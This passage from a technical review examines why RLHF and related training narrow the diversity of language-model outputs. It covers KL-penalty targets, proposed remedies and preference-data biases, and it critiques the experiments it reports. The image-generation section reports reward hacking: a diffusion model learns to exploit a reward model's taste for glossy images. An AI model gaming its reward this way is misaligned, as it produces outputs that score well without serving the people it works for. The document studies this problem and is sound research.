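When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, the answer that the target favours depends on β. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which the more common of two good answers has a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one has a reward of 1. The natural logarithms of their reference probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95, so the two are equally likely at the optimum when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, the trained distribution favoured the common answer at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.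 With many good answers, a single β will rarely make them all equally likely.

The penalty rules out total collapse in principle, but at common settings the target it specifies is still narrow in practice. This may seem to contradict Korbak and colleagues, who credit the penalty with keeping the original model's diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes a similar claim formally: if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum, and the model therefore can't collapse onto a few outputs. But that probability can be tiny. At β = 0.01 in the table, each of the three less favoured good kinds turns up about once in 22,000 draws, so users would almost never see one.

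The derivation also shows that no method can match the average reward of $G_\beta$ with a smaller KL divergence from the reference. A distribution that did would score higher on the objective than $G_\beta$, which already has the highest possible score. When the reference gives all outputs equal probability, as in the table, a smaller divergence means higher entropy. In this case, if quality means average reward and diversity means total entropy, the trade-off is unavoidable.

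But total entropy includes variety from bad answers. At β = 0.2, the optimum has an average reward of 0.922 and an entropy of 2.08 bits. An equal split among the four good kinds of answer has a slightly higher average reward, 0.925, and a lower entropy, 2 bits, yet it has more variety among good answers and no bad ones. The result about necessity therefore doesn't extend to diversity among good answers.

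### Why forward KL doesn't solve the problem

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The penalty in RLHF is the reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which averages over outputs from the model being trained. The forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, averages over outputs from the reference model. Textbooks often describe reverse KL as "mode seeking", meaning it settles on one peak of a distribution, and forward KL as "mass covering", meaning it spreads across all the peaks, so switching to forward KL looks like an easy way to keep diversity.

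GX-Chen and colleagues show that this rule of thumb applies to models that are too simple to match the target distribution. A single bell curve, for example, can't match a distribution with two peaks. Reverse KL fits the curve to one peak, while forward KL stretches it across both. A model flexible enough to give every output its own probability can match both peaks exactly with either divergence. They consider large language models flexible enough that the shape of the target matters much more than the choice of divergence.

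The rule also confuses the penalty with the target. A forward KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, and putting it in the objective produces a new target:

$$G_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers have equal rewards, their denominators are equal, so an answer that is 9 times as likely as the other in the reference model is still 9 times as likely at the optimum.

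When rewards are unequal, forward KL gives a less concentrated target than the usual penalty. Suppose there are only two possible answers, with equal reference probabilities and rewards that differ by 0.1. Solving for Λ shows that forward KL makes the higher-reward answer about 4.2 times as likely as the other at β = 0.05, and about 200 times as likely at β = 0.001. Under the usual penalty, those ratios are 7.4 and e¹⁰⁰. At β = 0.001 the forward KL target is still narrow, since the lower-reward answer appears in only 0.5% of draws, but the usual penalty would almost never produce that answer.

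Forward KL can also measure distance from $G_\beta$ itself. Minimising it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on outputs drawn from $G_\beta$. Drawing such outputs is impractical, but some methods approximate this by generating many answers and training on those with high rewards. Even a perfect version would only reproduce $G_\beta$, so the model would be narrow if $G_\beta$ is. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) nonetheless argue that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL in RLVR.

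### Changing the reward to broaden the target

The formula for the ratio of two outputs' probabilities also shows how to make the outputs equally likely. In the example with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the rare answer needs an extra reward of β log 9, which is about 0.11 at β = 0.05. The reward factor then favours the rare answer by 9 to 1, which cancels its 9 to 1 disadvantage in the reference model.

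GX-Chen and colleagues build a method on this, which they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For each batch of sampled answers, the developer sets a threshold τ for a good reward. Among the answers that reach it, the software picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, $z$. Every good answer $y$ then receives a new reward:

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

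Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. Substituting the new reward into the formula for $G_\beta$ cancels the reference probability of $y$, so every good answer has the same probability. The method needs no outside measure of how different two answers are.

MARA does this by ignoring differences in reward above the threshold. In the ten-kinds example, it gives all four good kinds equal shares, although one has a reward of 1 and the others 0.9. That makes sense if 0.9 is good enough and the remaining difference is mostly noise. But if the ranking of good answers is part of alignment, MARA trades some alignment for diversity.

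Free text poses another difficulty because the target is flat across exact wordings, not across ideas. If there are 1,000 acceptable ways to recommend the piano and 10 to recommend the guitar, a model that matches a perfectly flat target would still recommend the piano 99% of the time.

In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, had to generate a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted. With the usual objective, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one of the runs, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, the model learned the format in many runs and still gave 1 and 2 about equally often.

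The result supports the method, but it also shows a gap in the theory. When 1 and 2 earn equal rewards, the optimum of the usual objective keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. The runs that lost one answer therefore became less diverse than that optimum, unless the base model hardly ever produced a 2.

In a second experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two reinforcement learning algorithms that score each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt.

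| Model | Training reward | Reward from a different model | N-gram diversity | Embedding distance | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

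The project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) describes MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality, but the table supports a weaker claim. MARA's training reward is slightly lower than RLOO's, though it scores higher when a different model assigns the reward. The number of distinct kinds has a standard error of about 0.25, so the forward KL version of MARA probably improves on RLOO, but the reverse KL version's gain could easily be chance. Every trained model, including both versions of MARA, has a lower embedding distance than the base model.

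The third experiment used a model that writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined several properties, including how well the molecule binds to a protein and whether chemists could make it. With 10,000 reward calculations, MARA found an average of 6,834 different molecules with rewards above 0.80, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, a leading method. But by one measure, MARA's molecules covered fewer structurally distant groups, 59 compared with REINVENT's 67. On a harder task, MARA found 5,635 molecules to REINVENT's 5,433, though at a different setting of one training parameter REINVENT led by 5,544 to 5,353. Overall, MARA modestly increased the number of good molecules but did not clearly increase their structural variety.

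Developers could also change the reference model, which affects the relative probability of two outputs just as directly. For RLVR, *SAGE* keeps the penalty but reshapes the reference model at points where several lines of reasoning look plausible.

### Does the trouble start with expected reward?

In the experiment with 1s and 2s, most runs narrowed even though the rewards were equal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They study the path that training takes when the objective is expected reward (also called expected return) without a penalty.

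Their simplified learner chooses among a fixed list of outcomes, and training raises the expected reward in tiny, noiseless steps. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. They show that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Each outcome's update is its probability times its advantage, so the more common of two equally good outcomes grows faster. Suppose two good answers have probabilities of 60% and 30% and a bad answer has the remaining 10%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, so each good answer has an advantage of 0.1. Their updates are 0.06 and 0.03, which widens the gap between them although they are equally good. When good answers tie, every split among them is optimal. The equation adds to the result of Korbak and colleagues by showing why training still drifts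 towards an uneven split.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, which is too strong. If every outcome has the same reward, all advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. In the example, the drift depends on the bad answer's probability. Once that has fallen to 0.1%, the drift is about a hundredth as fast, assuming the good answers are still at about 2 to 1. The lead keeps growing, but more and more slowly, and real training would stop at some point. Their result also covers only expected reward. They write that KL regularisation makes no difference as long as expected reward remains the objective, but adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the optimum is then $G_\beta$.

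Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome. If twelve of sixteen correct samples give answer A and four give answer B, each A gets a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B gets 1/0.25, or 4, so the rewards for each answer total 16. Sinha and colleagues prove that, in the simplified setting, training with this rule converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards, so answers with equal rewards end up equally likely, whatever their starting probabilities.

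In their proof, the cross-entropy between the reward-proportional distribution and the model's own falls steadily, so the rule reduces a forward KL divergence from a new target. This target is broad because its probabilities are proportional to the reward, not to the exponential of the reward divided by β. For example, if there are only two outcomes, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, their target probabilities are 53% and 47%.

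A proportional target also gives more probability to mediocre answers. If four answers have a reward of 1 and a hundred have a reward of 0.1, the mediocre ones together get 71% of the probability. The method suits tasks where a check gives wrong answers a reward of exactly zero.

The rule also requires a way to tell when two outputs are the same outcome. That is easy when the outcome is the final number in a maths problem. But every story in a batch is different, so each would count as a separate outcome, all the rewards would grow by the same factor, and the rule would not affect which stories training favours. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become noisy when there are many possible outcomes, and that the rule doesn't directly fit algorithms such as PPO that learn to predict future reward.

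They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid answers that researchers can list in full. They trained Gemma-3 4B and measured what share of the valid answers appeared in its samples. They compared the method with GRPO and with FlowRL, which is also designed to match a distribution of rewards.

| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the observations | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
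| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit the data | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These differences are large, but the 43.9% for causal graphs is the best result from fifteen combinations of sample size and clipping threshold. With groups of only four samples, the method recovered 17.6%, barely more than GRPO.

Another experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A model that chose evenly among the paths would reach the first destination five times as often. The model trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached the first destination almost every time, while the one trained with inverse probability scaling kept visiting both. The GRPO model had found both destinations early in training, so a failure to discover the second doesn't explain its later preference for the first.

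The results for molecules are harder to interpret. In the task that allowed only one type of chemical reaction, inverse probability scaling found 1,478 molecules above the 0.80 threshold, and the baseline, REINVENT, found one. GX-Chen and colleagues reported 5,433 for REINVENT on a task with the same restriction, but with a different protein, a different way of combining the rewards and twice the budget. REINVENT seems to have failed almost completely in the newer set-up, so the gap between the two methods may be due as much to the set-up as to the methods themselves.

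An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributed mode collapse to the way training turns rewards into updates. It proposed a rule under which each action can receive only a finite amount of reinforcement, so that updates stop once the learner's predictions of future reward are consistent. In its example, one action has a reward of 10 and the other 100, and the learner doesn't collapse onto the higher-reward action even if it starts out choosing that action 99% of the time.

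### From the target to a trained model

Only some objectives and settings have a narrow optimum. The optimum is broader for MARA, for inverse probability scaling, and for removing bad answers while keeping the rest in proportion. Theory therefore doesn't support the claim that preference tuning must narrow a model's good answers, unless alignment itself means maximising a reward that ranks those answers. But theory also doesn't show that a trained model reaches its objective's optimum, whether broad or narrow. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to approximate the right one, and either mistake could produce a narrow model.

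Much of the software for reinforcement learning doesn't follow the gradient of the objective that developers write down. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the KL penalty. The software has to estimate the KL divergence from samples, as it does with entropy. One common estimator, K1, is the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each token. Another, K3, is $\rho-1-\log\rho$, where ρ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$. Both are correct on average, and K3 is usually less noisy.

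An estimate with the correct average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing a model's weights changes both the estimate for each sampled answer and which answers the model samples. If the estimate is in the loss, automatic differentiation accounts for only the first effect. For K1, that effect averages out to zero, so the penalty adds noise but no systematic pull towards the reference model, whatever the value of β. K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, gives the gradient of a forward KL at each token, on average. Of the four combinations Shah and colleagues studied, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for the stated objective, and only if the samples come from the current version of the model.

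They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with all four combinations. K3 in the reward made accuracy collapse partly or completely at every β they tried, and K1 in the loss was often unstable. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward was more accurate. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training data. These are measurements of accuracy, so they don't show how much diversity each combination preserves.

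They show that a reported β can describe a penalty that the software never applied correctly. A loss of diversity in a model trained with GRPO is poor evidence about $G_\beta$, because training was moving the model toward a different target. RLHF with PPO usually adds the penalty to the reward, so experiments that vary β in PPO, such as those by Kirk and colleagues, come closer to testing the theory.

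## Evidence from preference data: how raters and reward models narrow the target

The theory so far takes the rewards as given. In RLHF they come from people's comparisons of answers, so the narrowing might start with raters who all like the same kind of answer. It might also start later, when developers combine the judgements of raters with different preferences into one score.

### From comparisons to scores

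The Bradley-Terry model turns the share of raters who prefer one answer into a difference in reward. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the difference is the logarithm of the odds:

$$R(A)-R(B)=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41$$

Putting this into the optimum of the RLHF objective gives a rule for the odds of the two outputs:

$$\frac{G_\beta(A)}{G_\beta(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

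If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the optimum looks like this:

| β | Raters split 60/40 | Raters split 51/49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 51/49 |
| 0.1 | 98/2 | 60/40 |
| 0.05 | 99.97/0.03 | 69/31 |
| 0.01 | A every time | 98/2 |

At β = 1, the outputs match the split in the raters' preferences. Any lower value exaggerates the majority's share, and developers usually use values far below 1. So a model's outputs can be much less varied than its raters' preferences, even if the reward model fits their votes perfectly.

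Whether the exaggeration does any harm depends on why raters chose A 60% of the time. If sixty people in a hundred firmly want A and the rest firmly want B, a model that always gives A fails forty of them. But if all hundred would be slightly better off with A, and each misjudges this 40% of the time, always giving A serves everyone. Both cases produce the same comparisons and the same rewards. Developers could tell them apart by asking the same people twice, but the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for whether a person's two answers agree.

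### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. The KL penalty keeps a 51/49 split from becoming 100/0, as it would under reward alone, but it distorts the split in a different way, because the first factor in the rule above is the reference model's odds.

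Suppose β = 1 and 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the reference model favours A by 90 to 10, the optimum gives A 93% of the time. If it favours B by 90 to 10, the optimum gives A only 14% of the time, although most raters prefer it. The outputs match the raters' preferences only when β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, which a real language model rarely does. Xiao and colleagues stress that neither a perfect reward model nor replacing the KL divergence with a related measure of distance would help.

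They drew two random answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to measure how unevenly reference models spread probability. The reference model usually gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. They suspect that length is partly responsible, which weakens the result as evidence about opinions. If each token has a probability of one half, an answer that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely, even if it recommends the same thing. A model that recommends the piano and the guitar equally often can therefore give two exact texts very different probabilities.

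Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of a fixed size:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)-\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The optimum is now proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, by the same rearrangement that produced $G_\beta$. For two answers, this gives exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so a 60/40 split among raters becomes a 60/40 split among outputs. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other regulariser has this property, except those that differ only by terms that don't affect the optimum.

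In practice the plain version produced gibberish. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. (Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so a high value usually means unnatural text.) The likely reason is that there are so many possible texts. With OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, there are about 127 trillion three-token sequences. If each nonsense sequence has a reward 20 points below that of a good answer, each is about half a billion times less likely than the good answer, but together they are still more than 200,000 times more likely.

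Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the entropy bonus only for answers with high enough probability under the reference model, and used the ordinary penalty for the rest. They used KL divergence over pairs of answers to measure the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's. With Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57, and with OPT-1.3B it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. At β = 0.1, the best result for Llama was 1.33, compared with 1.53 for standard RLHF.

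These numbers are evidence of a closer match to the reward model, not of more varied text. In the Llama run that reached 1.57, entropy was 0.79, compared with 1.05 for standard RLHF. These values are small enough that they are probably per-token averages. Since the answers grew from 108 to 254 tokens, entropy per answer may have risen. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64.

### Raters who disagree

The 60/40 example treats the raters as one population. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask what happens when they belong to groups with different tastes. If $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the judgements and $p_u$ is the probability that its members prefer A to B, the reward model fits the average:

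$$p(A\succ B)=\sum_u \eta_u\,p_u(A\succ B)$$

They prove that the reward fitted to this average must differ from the reward that suits a distinctive group. If $\phi^*$ stands for the parameters of the pooled reward and $\phi_u^*$ for those of the group's own reward, then

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of the other groups, and $D$ limits the size of the reward model's features. The unavoidable error is larger for groups that are smaller and have more unusual preferences. A second theorem extends this result to the tuned model, which must serve such a group less well than a model trained for that group alone.

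An experiment with GPT-2 illustrates the result. The model was tuned on film reviews using preferences from two groups of raters. The majority cared only that the text was positive, and the minority only that it was concise. The tuned model wrote very positive reviews and ignored conciseness.

Chakraborty and colleagues' impossibility result concerns how well a single reward can serve each group, not how varied the outputs must be. Pooling the groups can even broaden the target. Suppose 60% of raters belong to a group that picks A 99% of the time and 40% to a group that picks B 99% of the time. The first group's choices alone would produce a reward gap of 4.6 between A and B. Pooling both groups' choices reduces the gap to 0.40, because they largely cancel. The output narrows in the next step, when a low β turns that small gap into near-certainty.

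Their remedy isn't designed to increase variety either. It fits several reward models, one for each group it detects, and trains the language model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. If one group gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the other group does the reverse, the best policy mixes A and B equally. But if a third answer earns 0.6 from both groups, the best policy always gives that answer. In the film example, a short, positive review would please everyone, so the model would need only one kind of output.

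Collection methods can remove disagreement from preference data before reward-model training begins. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, describes selection methods that favour pairs with a clear winner. A model learns more from each of these comparisons, but the selection leaves out near-ties, which would have taught it that two different answers are both good. The survey also describes the move from human raters to language models as judges, which tend to prefer longer answers, the first answer they read and answers from their own model family. A single judge model that always gives the same verdict on a pair would turn a 60/40 split among people into 100/0, for which the Bradley-Terry formula has no finite reward gap.

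### Errors in the reward model

A reward model can also favour a style that people don't. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in image generation in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. They treat the loss of diversity as a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being better.

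Chen and colleagues worked with FLUX.1.Dev, an open model that makes images from text, and HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on human choices between images. HPS-v2.1 overrates smooth, glossy pictures. In one case it gave a high score to an oily, overworked image whose prompt had asked for minimalism, although a human rated the image low. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy image lowered its score, which suggested a more general correction. With the image generator frozen, they learned a direction in the space where the reward model represents prompts. They then trained the generator on scores computed after shifting each prompt's representation along that direction, a method they call D²-Align.

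The diversity test uses 3,200 prompts that ask for particular kinds of faces, art styles, layouts and tones. The table compares the original model with D²-Align and with two reinforcement learning methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. CLIP, a second reward, measures how well an image matches its prompt. Higher is better in every column.

| Model and reward | HPS-v2.1 score | Prompt accuracy | Styles | Layouts | Tones |
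|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, no tuning | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| D²-Align, corrected HPS | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two Flow-GRPO rows are the most informative because they use the same algorithm and differ only in the reward. With HPS alone, the range of styles fell to a quarter of the original. Adding the second reward recovered about two thirds of that loss. The last two rows have the same HPS score and the same prompt accuracy, yet D²-Align keeps considerably more variety, so in this setting reaching that score did not require losing as much diversity. But D²-Align also trains the generator differently from Flow-GRPO, so the corrected reward may not explain the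 whole difference. Chen and colleagues report that the same correction reduced the collapse when they added it to other methods.

The benchmark measures only across-input diversity, and its prompts specify the desired variety. The result also concerns images and only one reward model, which has a known flaw. It is good evidence that a biased reward can cause collapse and that correcting the reward can undo much of it, but language models may lose diversity for other reasons.

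### A preference for familiar text

HPS-v2.1 departed from human taste. The next explanation applies even to a reward model that reproduces human taste exactly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically prefer familiar text. They base this on psychology: people tend to like what they have met before, and they tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the effect typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under a base model, which has learned what text usually looks like, and write the reward as

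$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how well the answer does its task, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. Dividing the reward by β and exponentiating it, as the optimum requires, turns the middle term into an extra power of the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

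The bias raises the odds of the more typical of two equally good answers, which would otherwise keep the odds they had in the reference model. If the reference model splits them 60/40, α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the split becomes 94/6. Among equally good answers, the effect is the same as lowering the temperature.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B Base, and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base. They also report checks on other preference datasets.

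A positive α is well supported, but "bias" is a strong word for it. Of two equally correct answers, one may be clearer or better organised, and clear writing also tends to be more predictable, so some of the estimated α may be a reward for good prose. HelpSteer also has ratings for coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a stricter test could match the pairs on those as well. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a later dataset in the series, found that only 5.9% of raters' written reasons mentioned style. This doesn't show that raters ignore style, because fluency could influence them without their noticing.

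The size of the effect is less certain than its direction and can't be inferred from the published exponent, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the estimate refers to an average over tokens, the exponent for an answer of $T$ tokens is $1+\alpha/(\beta T)$. For two answers of 100 tokens each, that is 1.057 instead of 6.7, and the 60/40 split becomes 61/39 instead of 94/6. The bias could still matter between kinds of answer that differ a lot in predictability. If the average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher for a conventional poem than for an unusual one, the conventional poem's reward is 0.285 higher, which multiplies its odds by 17 at β = 0.1.

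Sharpening also can't explain every case. It preserves the base model's ranking of equally good answers, so the base model's favourite should stay the favourite. But in janus's test of random numbers, the base model favoured 42 and text-davinci-002 favoured 97, even though text-davinci-002 was trained on outputs that people had rated.

*Verbalized Sampling* (ICML 2026) calls typicality bias "fundamental" in its abstract, but the formula implies that the loss of diversity is not necessary. Subtracting α log π_ref from the reward would give a target without the extra sharpening. Different data or a corrected reward could remove the bias, but better algorithms or more comparisons of the same kind would not.

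The way developers collect preferences makes it hard to judge whether giving people familiar text because they enjoy it counts as alignment. A rater compares two answers to one prompt and never learns that the model gives nearly the same answer to everyone else. Someone may reasonably prefer the more familiar of two jokes and still not want to hear it five times.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

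Zhang and colleagues looked for a prompt that avoids the problem, instead of retraining models on corrected preferences. If a tuned model is asked for one joke about coffee, the most typical reply is the most typical joke, but if it is asked for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical reply is a range of jokes whose distribution may resemble the one in the pretraining data. Their standard prompt requests five responses, each with a numerical probability, sampled either from the full distribution or only from its tails, where each response has a probability below 0.10.

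Asked directly for a story that opens with "Without a goodbye," one model wrote story after story in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves one side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, it wrote about a friend's curt email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

In the main tests, models wrote 30 poems, stories or jokes for each of 100 prompts per task. Measured by embedding distance, the method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

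| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all of the gain for jokes came from asking for five at once, but the probabilities made more of a difference for poems and stories.

Quality held up fairly well, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The standard prompt lowered it somewhat, though less in larger models. Versions that had the model reason first, or that spread the requests over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. These models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones. On 40 questions with many valid answers, such as naming a US state, the method found more of the valid answers, and almost all of its answers were still correct.

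The added variety also helped with training. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote sets of 1,000 competition mathematics questions, and the researchers fine-tuned small models on them. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% after training on questions from direct prompting, but rose to 34.3% with questions requested in plain lists and to 36.1% with questions from the standard version of the new prompt.

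*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many answers, it compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 77.6% with the Verbalized Sampling prompt. Llama 8B covered 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. When the researchers kept their own wording and added only the request for probabilities, coverage rose slightly for Llama and fell for GPT-4o. Much of Verbalized Sampling's benefit may therefore come from letting the model see its earlier answers, so that it can avoid repeating them.

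Either prompt drew out many good answers that the models rarely gave by default. Tuning had not erased these answers, which is evidence against the view that alignment required losing them. But this success is only weak evidence that typicality bias had suppressed them, because asking for a list would bring them out whatever the cause.

### How much of the loss comes from preferences

Zhang and colleagues also measured poem diversity at several training stages of Tülu 3 70B, which has public checkpoints. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With their method, the score stayed at around 30% throughout. After DPO, their method kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct prompting. The base model's score includes any bad poems it wrote, so these percentages don't measure how much useful variety was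 kept.

Of the 34.6 points lost under direct prompting, 24.6 were lost during SFT, before the model had trained on any preference pairs. So bias in the preference data can directly explain at most the remaining 10 points, or 29% of the loss. Raters' tastes could have contributed indirectly if the SFT examples came from models that had already been through preference tuning, as may have happened with text-davinci-002. It is also unclear how much of the 10 points typicality bias explains, since DPO on unbiased pairs might also have narrowed the model. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one with the ordinary reward and one with the typicality term subtracted, and compare their diversity at equal quality.

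Many models often write about a character called Elias and a lighthouse. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced this narrow habit in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

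## Controlled training experiments: changing the method, the penalty and the data

Hamilton and Mimno worked back from a finished model to the data behind its habit. In a controlled experiment, researchers take a known model, train several copies that differ in one respect, and compare the results. Kirk and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in 2023, and later studies have copied much of its design.

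### SFT, RLHF and best-of-16

The main task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the base model was LLaMA 7B. SFT used about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries. A reward model was trained on about 64,000 human comparisons, and PPO then trained the SFT model against it. Best-of-16 used the same SFT model and reward model without further training. It drew sixteen summaries and kept the one with the highest score.

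GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than a human-written one. In a small check, its judgements matched those of human labellers 69% to 74% of the time. RLHF beat SFT on both Reddit posts and news articles, which the summarisation training had not covered. Best-of-16 beat both methods. All three did worse on news by about the same amount, so on this task RLHF gave better summaries, but its performance fell just as much on unfamiliar input. RLHF had more of an advantage on a second task, following instructions. It held up much better than SFT on the hardest test, which used instructions with several steps.

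Kirk and colleagues based the diversity results mentioned earlier on sixteen summaries for each of 500 posts. In wording and embedding distance, RLHF greatly reduced diversity among summaries of the same post and slightly reduced it across summaries of different posts. Best-of-16 avoided the loss across posts.

Best-of-16 might reduce diversity less than PPO because a summary can be chosen only if it is among the sixteen drawn, which makes it at most sixteen times as likely as before. A summary that turns up once in a thousand draws can rise to 1.6% at most, whereas PPO can keep raising its probability over hundreds of updates. But best-of-16 can still narrow the range of summaries for a single post. If the highest-scoring summary has a probability of 10%, best-of-16 outputs it 81% of the time. The main results report best-of-16's diversity only across inputs, which wouldn't show this kind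 of narrowing.

The researchers repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of models. The smallest and largest gave these results:

| Diversity measure | SFT, 125 million parameters | RLHF, 125 million | SFT, 6.7 billion | RLHF, 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams, same post | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Embedding distance, same post | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| N-grams, different posts | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
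| Embedding distance, different posts | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

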